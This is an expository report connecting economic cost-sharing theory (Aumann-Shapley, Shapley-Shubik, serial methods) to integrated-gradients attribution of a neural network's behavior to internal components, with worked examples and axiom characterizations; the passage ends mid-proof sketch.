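# What Aumann-Shapley cost sharing implies for attributing a model's behavior to its components

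## What does it mean to share out a model's behavior among its parts?

Cost sharing is a branch of economics that studies how to divide a joint cost among the people, products or departments that cause it. In machine learning, attribution is the similar task of dividing a neural network's output among the things that produced it. At first, researchers mostly divided the output among the network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image. They increasingly divide it among the network's internal parts to find out which ones account for a particular behavior.

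Economists and machine-learning researchers use the same formula under different names. Economists call it the Aumann-Shapley method, after the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and machine-learning researchers call it integrated gradients. Economists have spent about fifty years proving theorems about this method and its rivals, including that some reasonable-looking requirements cannot all hold at once. Whether those theorems apply to the parts of a network depends on how closely the problem of dividing a model's behavior among its parts matches the problem of sharing a cost.

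### The cost sharing problem

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency founded in the 1930s, built dams that served navigation, flood control and power generation, and the law required it to divide the cost among those purposes. *Cost Allocation* (Young, 1985) uses figures based on the agency's own data, in which serving all three purposes cost $412.6 million. One obvious way to divide this is to charge each purpose the amount that leaving it out would have saved, which was $111.0 million for power, $45.2 million for navigation and $33.8 million for flood control. Those charges add up to only $190.0 million, leaving more than half of the cost unassigned to any particular purpose. The other obvious way is to charge each purpose what it would have cost to build for it alone, but those charges add up to $554.4 million, far more than the actual cost.

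Young identifies such problems by two features. The charges must cover the cost exactly, and there is no objective basis for assigning the cost to specific products.

The physical flow of goods can be a misleading basis for sharing costs. *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems* (Samet, Tauman and Zang, 1984) gives an example. Two depots hold 20 units each, and two destinations, A and B, need 20 units each. Shipping a unit from the near depot costs 10 to A and 15 to B; from the far depot it costs 1,000 to A and 1,500 to B. The cheapest plan supplies A from the far depot, for 20,000, and B from the near one, for 300. If each destination pays for its own shipments, A pays 20,000 of the 20,300, even though A is cheaper to supply from either depot. A's shipments are expensive only because the near depot's units go to B, where they save more.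 Similarly, the part of a network through which a signal visibly passes need not be the part that best accounts for it.

The version of the problem that carries over to networks has continuous quantities instead of yes-or-no purposes. *Cost sharing* (Haimanko, 2001) defines a cost problem as a pair (f, a), where the list a gives the quantity of each commodity produced and the function f gives the cost of producing any bundle up to a, with f(0) = 0. A solution sets a price per unit for each commodity. A commodity's cost share is its price times its quantity, and the shares must sum to f(a).

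The first practical use was setting telephone rates at Cornell University, where Billera, Heath and Raanan worked. In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates* (1978), they asked how an organization that buys services in bulk can recover the money from many small users, at fair rates that cover all costs. They modeled the problem as a non-atomic game, a cooperative game with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. They then derived the rates from the game's "value", which assigns to every group of players its contribution to the total.

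Samet and colleagues illustrate the idea with a heap of several types of corn. They treat the heap as a continuum of players and define the cost of any part of it as the cost of producing that part. The price of a type of corn is the contribution of one unit of it to the cost of the whole heap. Economists later showed that the same prices follow from axioms about costs and quantities, without any game. The axioms make the theory useful for networks because they don't depend on what the commodities are.

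### The same problem inside a network

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer turns a list of numbers, called activations, into another list, and the last layer produces the output. In a language model, the output is a score, called a logit, for every word or word fragment that could come next. A higher logit makes that word or fragment more likely.

Researchers divide the inside of such a model in several ways. A neuron is a unit that computes one number. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, an attention head copies information from one position in the text to another. A learned feature is a pattern of activity spread over many neurons. Researchers extract these features with a second trained model because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The connections between these parts also matter, since one head may affect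 the answer only through another. This report uses "component" for any internal part that receives credit, including all of these. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers say carries out a behavior, such as working out which person a pronoun refers to.

Sharing out a behavior requires a single number that measures it, called the metric. For a model completing "The capital of France is", a natural metric is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". It also requires a baseline, a reference state from which to measure each component's activation. The baseline could be zero, the component's mean activation over many texts, or its activation on a contrasting prompt, such as the same sentence about Italy. A component's share is the part of the metric's change from baseline to actual state that a method credits to that component.

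| Cost sharing | Neural network |
| --- | --- |
| Commodity or customer | Component |
| Quantity demanded | Activation, measured from the baseline |
| Zero demand | Baseline |
| Cost function | Metric, as a function of the activations |
| Total cost | Metric at the actual state minus metric at the baseline |
| Cost share | Share |
| Budget balance | Completeness |

If the components are all the neurons of one layer, the cost function is the fixed calculation after that layer, which takes in their activations and outputs the metric. An attention head produces a list of numbers instead of one, but we can treat each entry as a separate quantity and add up the shares afterwards. Components in different layers are harder to handle because activations in a later layer depend on those in an earlier one, whereas the cost-sharing model above takes each customer's order as given rather than computing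 it from the other orders. The translation is therefore simplest when all the components come from one layer.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) worked out this translation for functions of any kind, six years before Sundararajan and two other colleagues introduced integrated gradients for neural networks. The 2011 paper considers variables that change from one set of values to another and divides the resulting change in the function among the variables. Cost sharing is the special case in which the starting values are all zero and the function never decreases.

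### Completeness, additivity and dummy

Here x is the list of actual activations x₁, …, xₙ, x′ is the baseline, F is the metric, and sᵢ(F) is the share of component i. Most of the theory starts from three requirements on these shares.

Completeness means that the shares sum to the whole change in the metric:

s₁(F) + … + sₙ(F) = F(x) − F(x′)

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) point out in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that completeness gives the size and sign of a share their meaning. If the metric is a difference of logits, a share of 0.7 is 0.7 logits of the change, and a negative share means the component pushed the metric down.

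The requirement that the shares add up to the total change is easy to violate. Sun and Sundararajan give the example of a firm whose spending on an imported good is the amount bought, times the foreign price, times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90, an increase of 86. One natural method is to multiply the change in each variable by the function's slope in that variable at the final values. This gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate. These shares add up to 130.5, about one and a half times the actual increase.

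Additivity means that the shares for a sum of two metrics are the sums of the shares for each:

sᵢ(F + G) = sᵢ(F) + sᵢ(G)

Young motivates this requirement with an example from accounting. A firm sorts its costs into categories such as operations, maintenance and interest, and wants each division's total charge to be the same however the accountants draw the categories. The analogous case in a network is a metric that is a sum, such as a score added up over several words of an answer.

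Dummy means that a component that can never change the metric gets nothing. If F stays constant as xᵢ varies, whatever values the other activations take, then sᵢ(F) = 0. Sun and Sundararajan also define a local version, which requires only that the component make no difference anywhere in the range between baseline and actual values. The local version seems more useful for networks. A neuron might affect the metric only when its activation exceeds 10. On a prompt where every activation stays between 0 and 3, that neuron is irrelevant, though it is not a dummy in the global sense. Backup components are not dummies. If two heads do the same job and removing either one alone leaves the model's answer unchanged, each still makes a difference when the other is off.

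These three requirements determine the shares when the metric is a sum of pieces that each involve a single component. For example, suppose G(a,b) = a − b, with a = 5, b = 4 and a baseline of zero. The pieces are a and −b. In the piece a, component b is a dummy and gets 0, so by completeness component a gets all 5. In the piece −b, component a is the dummy and component b gets −4. By additivity, the shares for the whole metric are 5 and −4, which sum to the total of 1.

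### A metric that does not split

Now suppose the metric is F(a,b) = a²b, with a = 1, b = 2 and a baseline of zero. It is 2 at the actual state and 0 at the baseline, so the total to share out is 2.

Multiplication of this kind is common inside language models. An attention head's output, for instance, is the information it reads multiplied by its attention weights, and both factors depend on the text. The example includes a square so that the two components play different roles.

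To find out what a component does, researchers usually set it to its baseline, let the rest of the network run, and record the change in the metric, called the component's removal effect. Without a, the metric is 0² × 2 = 0, and without b, it is 1² × 0 = 0. Each component therefore has a removal effect of 2, and the effects sum to 4, twice the total change to be explained. Starting from the baseline and switching on either component alone gives 0, so these effects sum to 0. Removing the components one after the other gives effects that sum to 2, but the entire change is attributed to whichever component is removed first.

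In the Tennessee Valley, the savings from dropping each purpose added up to less than the total cost, because the purposes shared a dam and dropping one left much of the dam still to build. Here the removal effects add up to more than the total, because each component is useless without the other. Each removal effect of 2 correctly describes what would happen if one component were gone, but the two effects don't divide the total between the components. Dividing it requires a further rule.

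Completeness requires only that the two shares sum to 2. Neither component is a dummy, and a²b can't be written as a sum of terms that each involve one component. An even split of 1 and 1 is reasonable because neither component achieves anything alone and removing either one lowers the metric by the same amount. But doubling a would raise the metric from 2 to 8, while doubling b would raise it only to 4, which is a reason to give a more. And b has the larger activation, which might be a reason to give b more if the two are in comparable units. These considerations all appear in some form in the cost sharing literature, and they lead to different methods.

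Different methods give noticeably different answers in practice, at least for inputs, where researchers have compared them most. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites an experiment in which Krishna and colleagues ran six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that the methods ranked the inputs identically. The choice of method can therefore change which parts appear to matter most.

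### Where the translation is loose

The function a²b would be a valid cost function. It is zero when nothing is produced, it is smooth, and for positive quantities it never falls when a quantity rises. Economists assume these properties in cost-sharing problems. Since no customer's demand ever lowers the total cost, no customer should receive a negative share.

Raising an activation in a network may raise the metric, lower it, or do one and then the other, and components often have opposing effects, as a and b do in the metric a − b. Negative shares are therefore legitimate. When all shares are nonnegative and sum to the total, each lies between zero and the total, and it makes sense to say that a component accounts for 30 percent of the behavior. But with a = 5 and b = 4 in a − b, the shares are 5 and −4 and the total is 1, so component a would account for 500 percent. With a = b = 4, the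 shares are 4 and −4, which satisfy completeness because they sum to the total of zero. A small total is therefore not evidence that the components have small effects, since large effects can cancel.

A second difference is the baseline. Zero demand means the same thing for every customer, but a network has no agreed state that counts as "nothing". Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices for inputs, including zeros, the population mean, samples from the training data, and purpose-built references such as a blurred image. The choice can decide the result. Integrated gradients gives no credit to an input that equals its baseline value, so with a black image as the baseline, black pixels get none, even if they make up the blackbird in the picture. Likewise, with a baseline of zero, a neuron with zero activation would get no credit even if its inactivity affected the answer.

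One can't avoid the issue either by solving two ordinary cost sharing problems, one for the actual prompt and one for the contrasting prompt, both measured from zero, and subtracting. Sun and Sundararajan found that this shortcut breaks the local version of dummy. Suppose component a matters only up to an activation of 1, so that the metric is b times the smaller of a and 1. On the contrasting prompt a = 2 and b = 1, and on the actual prompt a = 3 and b = 2. The metric rises from 1 to 2, and since a is above 1 throughout, the whole rise is due to b. But measured from zero, both components are necessary on both prompts. If one splits each total evenly, a gets 1 on the actual prompt and ½ on the contrasting one, so subtraction gives component a a share of ½ even though it didn't contribute to the rise.

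The axioms also need a justification. Young treats cost allocation as a question of fairness and tests a principle of fairness by whether it is compelling enough that parties with different interests would voluntarily agree to it. Some of the field's requirements rest directly on this test, such as the rule that no group should pay more than it would cost that group to go it alone. Neurons have no interests and cannot leave the network, so requirements that rest on consent or incentives need another argument before they apply to components, and some may not have one. The case for completeness, which requires the shares to sum to the total, only partly carries over. Economists need completeness because somebody has to pay the bill, and that reason doesn't apply to a logit. But completeness still seems reasonable as bookkeeping, because it ensures that no part of the change is left out or counted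 twice.

These differences have already caused one well-known error. A path method moves all components from baseline to actual value along some route and credits each with the change it causes on the way. When Sundararajan and his colleagues introduced integrated gradients in 2017, they relied on a 2004 cost-sharing theorem by Friedman to argue that only path methods satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity (additivity plus a rule for rescaled metrics) and the condition that shares depend only on the function the network computes. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the theorem does not carry over directly. Friedman's routes never double back, and his theorem assumes nondecreasing costs and nonnegative shares. A route that doubles back can give a component a negative share even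 when the metric never falls as any component rises. A method that uses such a route meets every condition on the 2017 list, although the assumptions of cost sharing exclude it. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding the missing assumption as an axiom: if the metric never decreases on the way from baseline to actual state, no share may be negative.

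## How does the Aumann-Shapley method divide a total, and which axioms single it out?

The Aumann-Shapley method is the path method that follows the straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual state x. After a fraction t of the path, the activations are x′ + t(x − x′), so every component has covered the same fraction of its own distance. At t = ½, a component that goes from 0 to 1 is at ½, and one that goes from 0 to 2 is at 1.

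### The formula

Over the next small step dt, component i moves by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)dt. The effect on the metric is that movement times the slope ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the metric changes when xᵢ moves and the other activations stay put. The method credits component i with this effect at every step and adds up the credits:

sᵢ(F) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

A component's share is therefore the distance it moves times the metric's average slope with respect to that component along the line. The shares sum to the metric's total change, a property called completeness, because the credits in each small step sum to the metric's change in that step.

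In the running example, F(a,b) = a²b with a = 1, b = 2 and a baseline of zero. At stage t the activations are t and 2t, so the slope in a is 2ab = 4t² and the slope in b is a² = t². The average of t² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so a's share is 1 × 4/3 = 4/3 and b's share is 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. The shares sum to F(1,2) = 2.

Without the averaging, the slopes at the actual state would give shares of 4 and 2, which overshoot the total, as the shares did for the importing firm. Slopes at the actual state can also give shares that are too small. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from then on. If x goes from 0 to 2, the slope at 2 is zero, so x would get no share, although it caused the whole rise. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average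 slope is ½ and averaging gives x a share of 2 × ½ = 1.

The formula for integrated gradients in that paper is the one above, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that it corresponds to the Aumann-Shapley method. An attribution problem becomes a cost sharing problem when everything is measured from the baseline. The function G(z) = F(x′ + z) − F(x′) is zero at z = 0, like a cost function, and the quantities of the goods are z = x − x′. The Aumann-Shapley price of a good is the average slope of G with respect to that good along the straight line from 0 to z, and its share is price times quantity. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the formula to a network's inputs, but it works equally well for a hidden layer, with F as the calculation from that layer onward.

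A computer approximates the integral by averaging over a finite number of points. With four points in the running example, at t = ⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞, the shares are about 1.31 and 0.66. Completeness requires them to sum to 2, but they sum to 1.97. This gap is a check on the numerical error, though errors in different shares can cancel.

### Products and exponents

Suppose the metric is a product of powers of the components' activations, measured from the baseline, where component i has exponent mᵢ and the exponents sum to k. At stage t, the metric is tᵏ times its final value, and component i receives credit at a rate of mᵢtᵏ⁻¹ times that final value. Integrating over t gives component i the fraction mᵢ/k of the total. In the running example, a²b, the exponents are 2 and 1, so a gets two thirds of the total and b gets one third.

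The sizes of the activations affect the total but not the split. The method resolves the conflict between considerations in this example in favor of sensitivity: a gets more than b because a given percentage change in a moves the metric twice as much as the same percentage change in b. When an attention weight multiplies the information a head reads, the weight and the information each have exponent 1, so each gets half.

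Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a more extreme case, with exponents of 100 and 1 and both variables 2 above the baseline. The total is 2¹⁰¹, and the Aumann-Shapley method gives 100/101 of it to the first variable. They find this equitable and call an even split naive. Their judgment seems right if a share should reflect sensitivity to small changes. But removing either variable has the same effect, as with a and b in the running example.

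Additivity extends the rule to any polynomial, since we can expand the polynomial around the baseline and split each term. The exponents therefore depend on the baseline. If b starts from 1 instead of 0 in the running example, we can write b = 1 + c, and the metric becomes a² + a²c. Both terms equal 1 at the actual state, so the total is still 2. Component a gets all of the first term and two thirds of the second, for a share of 5/3, and b gets the remaining 1/3.

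### From a crowd of players to a price

The formula came from game theory. Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 for games with finitely many players. If the players arrive one at a time in random order, each player's value is the average amount that their arrival adds to what the group can achieve, or to what it costs.

One can apply this directly to costs by treating each customer as a player, but Mirman, Tauman and Zang give two objections in their chapter of the volume that Young edited. A customer must join a group with their whole order or not at all, so they can't split its production between groups. The cost assigned to a product would also depend on how customers divide a fixed total output among themselves. They instead treat infinitesimal quantities of the goods as the players, so that any bundle up to the total counts as a possible group.

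Aumann and Shapley had already developed the theory of such games. In *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (1968), they extended the value to a continuum of players using axioms such as symmetry, linearity and positivity, and derived an explicit formula for one class of games. Their 1974 book, *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, set out the full theory. Mertens's *The Shapley Value in the Non Differentiable Case* describes the book's "diagonal formula" as giving each infinitesimal player their marginal contribution to everyone who precedes them in a random order.

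The heap of corn shows why this produces a straight line. Suppose the heap is one third yellow and two thirds white, and the grains arrive in random order. The grains already there when a new one arrives are a random sample of the heap. With a continuum of grains, that sample is also exactly one third yellow and two thirds white, so it is a scaled-down copy of the heap. The new grain adds the marginal cost of its color at that scale. Because the grain is equally likely to arrive at any point in the order, its price is its expected contribution, which is the marginal cost averaged evenly over all scales from 0 to 1.

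Aumann and Shapley left open whether their axioms imply that the value depends only on these proportional groups. Neyman (1977) proved in *Continuous Values Are Diagonal* that every continuous value depends only on them.

The random-order argument justifies the method less well inside a network. Grains of corn can arrive separately, but an activation of 2 is a single number, and nothing in the network corresponds to its parts arriving in random order among the parts of other activations. The later derivation from axioms about the cost function alone transfers better.

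### The economists' axioms

Two papers gave such derivations independently in 1982. Billera and Heath's *Allocation of Shared Costs* showed that exactly one procedure satisfies four desirable properties. Mirman and Tauman's *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices* obtained the same prices and also proved that an equilibrium exists when consumers respond to them. Mirman and Tauman list five axioms, but Haimanko credits both papers with the uniqueness result for the same five properties. Samet and Tauman's *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (1982) gives the clearest account, illustrating the axioms and providing another proof.

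**Cost sharing** is completeness, and **additivity** is the requirement already described, applied to prices. The other three need more explanation.

**Positivity** requires that no price be negative if the cost function never falls as quantities rise. A network's metric usually falls as some activations rise, so the axiom rarely applies to it directly. Together with the other axioms, however, it constrains the prices of every smooth metric. Suppose all of F's slopes lie between −ε and ε. Then ε(x₁ + … + xₙ) + F and ε(x₁ + … + xₙ) − F never fall as quantities rise, so neither can have a negative price. By additivity, each price for F must lie between −ε and ε. Two metrics with nearly the same slopes throughout the range between baseline and actual state must therefore give a hidden activation nearly the same share.

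**Rescaling** requires that changing a good's units changes its price only by the conversion factor. If a good costs 2 per kilogram, it must cost 2,000 per metric ton, so the customer's bill stays the same. The axiom is at least as well justified for hidden activations, because their units are often arbitrary. In many networks, one can double a neuron's activation and halve its outgoing weights without changing the network's output.

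**Consistency** requires that goods which affect cost only through their sum have the same price. In Samet and Tauman's example, a manufacturer makes red and blue cars, and the cost depends only on the total number of cars. Red and blue cars must then have the same price, equal to the price if all cars were treated as one good. If two neurons affect the rest of the network only through the sum of their activations, the axiom requires that they get equal credit per unit of activation.

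The dummy axiom is not on the list because it follows from the other axioms, as Haimanko shows. Suppose the cost does not depend on some good, whose price is p. Replace that good in the cost function with the mixture 0.7y + 0.3z, where y and z are new goods, each in the same quantity as the old one. Consistency and rescaling imply prices of 0.7p for y and 0.3p for z. But the cost does not depend on either good, so swapping them changes nothing and their prices must be equal, which requires p = 0.

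### How the axioms force the formula

With one good, completeness fixes the price at the average cost, F(a)/a. This is why, as Bogetoft notes in *Applied cost allocation*, economists often interpret the method as generalized average cost. Consistency and rescaling extend this to functions of a weighted sum, such as (2a + b)³, where 2a and b act as two quantities of the same good and so split the cost in proportion to their sizes. Samet and Tauman's proof then uses the fact that every polynomial is a combination of powers of such sums.

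The running example shows how this works. Expanding the brackets confirms that

6a²b = (2a + b)³ − 2(a + b)³ − 6a³ + b³

and each piece on the right has a forced split at a = 1, b = 2:

| Piece | Value | Share of a | Share of b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2a + b)³ | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| −2(a + b)³ | −54 | −18 | −36 |
| −6a³ | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| b³ | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum, 6a²b | 12 | 8 | 4 |

Dividing by 6 gives 4/3 and 2/3 again, without an integral. Polynomials can approximate any other smooth function and its slopes as closely as desired. The consequence of positivity described above then guarantees that the polynomials' prices converge to the function's prices.

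Samet and Tauman show that the four axioms other than completeness restrict the price to a weighted average, with nonnegative weights, of slopes along the straight line. Putting all the weight at the end of the line gives marginal cost prices, the economists' counterpart of multiplying a network's final slope by the activation. Completeness then requires the weights to be even, because weights that favored one stretch of the line would give the wrong total for a cost function that rises only in that stretch.

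### Proportionality in a network

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove a version of this result for neural networks, including those with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. They show that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, proportionality, and the rule that no share is negative when the metric never decreases from baseline to actual state.

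Affine scale invariance extends invariance under rescaling to changes of zero point and sign. Converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius should not change its share, provided that the baseline is converted too. This is useful for hidden activations because adding a constant to a neuron and subtracting its effect in the next layer leaves the computation unchanged, and the direction in which a learned feature counts as positive can be arbitrary.

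Proportionality fills the role of consistency. It requires that, with a baseline of zero, each share be proportional to its activation if the metric depends only on the sum of the activations. In the motivating example, the return on an investment depends only on the total number of dollars, so each investor's payout should be proportional to the dollars they put in. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that this makes less sense when investors contribute different kinds of things. They also concede that the axiom seems at first glance more sensible in cost sharing than in machine learning, and that its suitability depends on the application.

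Some such axiom is necessary, however. Sun and Sundararajan found that dummy, additivity, affine scale invariance, a nonnegativity condition and anonymity (the labels of the variables don't matter) determine a unique method only for functions that are sums of single-variable functions and products in which no variable has an exponent above 1. For ab, every method that meets these conditions gives equal shares. The function a²b is outside this class because a is squared. At a = 1, b = 2, the Aumann-Shapley method splits it into 4/3 and 2/3, whereas the Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over orders of switching components on, splits it into 1 and 1. The two methods also disagree on (a + b)³, which is 27 at the same point. Proportionality requires shares of 9 and 18, but the Shapley-Shubik method gives 10 and 17.

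A good argument for proportionality in transformers is that the attention heads in a layer add their outputs to a running total, and later layers receive only that total. If one head contributes 3 to an entry of the total and another contributes 1, the later computation does not depend on which units came from which head, so every unit should get equal credit.

But the argument is about units, and researchers usually want to know about heads. Suppose one head contributes 3, another contributes 1, and the metric jumps from 0 to 1 when the total passes 2. The first head can cause the jump alone. The second is neither sufficient nor necessary for the jump, yet proportionality gives it a quarter of the credit.

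Opposing contributions cause a worse problem. Suppose one head contributes 4 and another −3, so the total is 1 and the metric stays at 0. Proportionality requires shares of 4c and −3c for some number c. Completeness requires these to sum to 0, so c = 0 and both heads get nothing. But without the second head, the total would be 4 and the metric would rise to 1. A head that suppresses a behavior therefore gets the same share as one that does nothing. This can't happen with the economists' cost functions, because quantities are positive and costs are nondecreasing, so if the whole bundle costs zero, every part of it does too. Outside economics, proportionality therefore has some appeal when contributions have the same sign, but much less when they have opposite signs, as they often do in networks.

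### Starting from products instead

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also characterize the method without assuming proportionality. For a product of powers, they require each component's credit to be proportional to its exponent, and they extend this rule to polynomials by linearity. They extend it to other smooth functions through Taylor approximations, which are polynomials that match a function's value and derivatives at one point, here the baseline. Adding higher powers usually improves the match near that point. The last axiom requires the shares for these approximations to converge to the shares for the function itself.

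For a hidden activation, the exponent rule gives a component more credit the more times the calculation multiplies by it. For example, a component that affects both a head's attention weight and the information the head reads enters the product through both factors. This extra credit is easier to defend in a network than a principle about investors' dollars. But it isn't an independent reason to accept the method's other results. The rule leads to the same formula, so it also gives zero to both opposing heads in a smooth version of that example.

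The Taylor condition also excludes some smooth functions, because a smooth function's Taylor approximations may not converge far from the baseline. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a common component of networks, is smooth everywhere, but its Taylor approximations around zero converge only for activations between −π and π. Beyond that range, adding terms makes the approximations worse, and by completeness the shares diverge too. The polynomials in Samet and Tauman's proof avoid this problem by matching the function and its slopes over the whole range. Requiring convergence for those polynomials instead would extend the characterization to every smooth metric.

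ReLU networks need separate treatment because their slopes change abruptly at kinks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace each ReLU with a smooth curve and show that, as the curve sharpens, the shares converge to those the formula gives for the original network. This result requires the straight line to cross kinks, not run along them. The function max(a, b) breaks this condition when a = b = 1 and the baseline is zero, because it has a kink at every point of the line, so the slopes in the formula don't exist. Haimanko handles such cases by averaging slopes taken just off the line in random directions, which here gives each component ½. He proved that this is the only extension that satisfies the five economic axioms on two classes of cost functions, one convex and the other piecewise linear and nondecreasing, but most networks belong to neither class.

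## When does a component's share depend on the path from baseline to activation?

The straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the actual activations. For the metric a²b with a = 1 and b = 2, one could also raise a all the way before touching b, or raise both at the same speed until a reaches 1 and then continue with b alone. Each route defines a path method. If γ(t) is the list of activations at stage t and γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which component i is moving, the share of component i is

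sᵢ(F) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) γᵢ′(t) dt

On the straight line the speed is always xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which gives the Aumann-Shapley formula.

### Why the total is fixed and the shares are not

Every path method, including Aumann-Shapley, satisfies completeness because the credits in each small step sum to the metric's change in that step. Passing a completeness check is therefore no evidence that the path was a good choice.

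Lerma and Lucas (2021) prove in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that completeness holds for functions whose steepness has an upper limit, which covers common networks, as long as the slopes exist at almost every point of the path itself. Sundararajan and his colleagues assumed in 2017 that a network only had to be continuous and have slopes almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas point out that Cantor's staircase meets those conditions but violates completeness. It climbs continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0 instead of 1.

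A component's share is the same along every path only if the component doesn't interact with any other. For a metric F with continuous second derivatives, the exact condition is that ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = 0 for every other component j, at every state where each activation lies between its baseline and its actual value. This mixed derivative measures how quickly the slope of F in xᵢ changes as xⱼ changes.

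If all the mixed derivatives of component i are zero, the metric's slope in xᵢ depends on xᵢ alone. The metric is then g(xᵢ) plus some function of the other activations, and component i gets g(xᵢ) − g(x′ᵢ) on every route. Now suppose the mixed derivative with some xⱼ is positive at some point. By continuity, it is positive on a small rectangle around that point in which only xᵢ and xⱼ vary. Take two routes that differ only in how they get around this rectangle, where the first raises xᵢ before xⱼ and the second raises xⱼ before xᵢ. Component i gets a larger share on the second route, because the slope in xᵢ is higher after xⱼ has risen. The difference is the integral of the mixed derivative over the rectangle. If the mixed derivative is negative, component i gets a smaller share on the second route.

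With two components, if two routes don't cross, a component's shares under them differ by the integral of the mixed derivative over the area between the routes. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the metric x₁x₂, where both variables go from 0 to 1 and the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere. On a graph with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the share of x₁ is the area under the route and the share of x₂ is the area above it.

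If two components each need the other to have an effect, the one that moves later along the path gets the credit, because the other has already moved. The earlier one gets the credit if they duplicate each other, as backup heads do.

In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, but the shares can still depend on the path because the variables interact at the kinks. The share of xᵢ is independent of the path when the metric can be written as a function of xᵢ plus a function of everything else. This is impossible for min(x₁, x₂). Sundararajan and colleagues note that when x₁ goes from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 3, the straight line gives the whole change to x₁, whereas averaging over the two orders of switching the variables on gives each of them ½. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

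### Three methods that rank the components differently

The serial method, which is prominent in the cost sharing literature alongside the Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik methods, raises all components at the same absolute speed and stops each one when it reaches its actual value.

Moulin and Shenker's *Serial Cost Sharing* (1992) proposed the serial method for agents who share one technology. The agent with the smallest demand pays 1/n of what it would cost to serve n agents with that demand. The agent with the next smallest demand pays the same amount, plus an equal share of the extra cost of raising every agent except the first to the second agent's demand, and so on. If the cost is (a + b)³ with demands a = 1 and b = 2, serving two agents with a demand of 1 each would cost 8, so the first agent pays 4. The second pays 4 plus the remaining 19, or 23. Friedman and Moulin's *Three Methods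 to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* later compared serial cost sharing with Aumann-Shapley pricing and methods based on random orders when the agents demand different kinds of goods.

For the running example, a²b, the serial route starts along the diagonal, where both activations equal some number s. The slope in a is 2s² and the slope in b is s², so when both activations reach 1, a's share is 2/3 and b's is 1/3. Then a stays at 1 while b rises from 1 to 2. The slope in b is 1 over this stretch, which adds 1 to b's share and brings it to 4/3.

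| Method | Route | Shares of a and b for a²b | Shares of a and b for (a + b)³ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley-Shubik | a then b, averaged with b then a | 1 and 1 | 10 and 17 |
| Aumann-Shapley | Straight line | 4/3 and 2/3 | 9 and 18 |
| Serial | Equal speed until each one stops | 2/3 and 4/3 | 4 and 23 |

All three methods satisfy completeness, additivity and dummy, but they rank the contributions to a²b differently. One gives a the larger share, another gives b the larger share, and the third gives them equal shares. The area rule explains the reversal. The mixed derivative is 2a, and its integral over the region between the straight line and the serial route is 2/3, which is the amount by which a's share falls when one switches from the Aumann-Shapley method to the serial method.

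In economics, the serial method is meant to protect small users from large ones. If b were 10 instead of 2, the serial share of a would still be 2/3, while its Aumann-Shapley share would rise to 20/3. There is no obvious reason to protect a neuron with a small activation in this way. Equal speed is also meaningful only if the activations are in comparable units.

### Friedman's theorem

Each of these methods uses either one route or an average over several. In *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, Friedman (2004) gave a direct proof that every additive cost sharing method that satisfies dummy is a weighted average of path methods. The theorem assumes that costs never fall as quantities rise, that shares are nonnegative and add up to the total cost, and that quantities never decrease along a route. The weights can depend on the quantities demanded but not on the cost function.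 The Shapley-Shubik method gives equal weight to n! routes, one for each order of the n components, while the Aumann-Shapley and serial methods each use a single route.

The reason is easiest to see when quantities are whole numbers. Wang proved this case in 1999, and Moulin and Vohra generalized his result in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (2003) by representing a method as a flow on a grid. The grid contains every bundle between nothing and the full order, with an edge from one bundle to another when adding one unit of one good turns the first into the second.

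1. Any nondecreasing cost function on the grid is a sum of positive multiples of step functions. A step function is 0 for some bundles and 1 for the rest, and it never drops back to 0 as quantities rise. By additivity, we know the whole method once we know how it divides the 1 in each step function.
2. Two step functions have the same sum as their maximum and minimum, which are also step functions. Additivity therefore lets us give each agent a number at every grid point, such that the agent's share of any step function is the sum of its numbers over the points where the function is 1.
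3. We can read an agent's number at a point as the flow that arrives there minus the flow that leaves. Because shares are nonnegative, the points that send out flow can supply the points above them that need it. Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about matching, then guarantees a flow that only ever moves upward along the edges. Since the shares of each step function sum to 1, the agents' flows combine into a single unit that travels from the empty bundle to the full one without loss.
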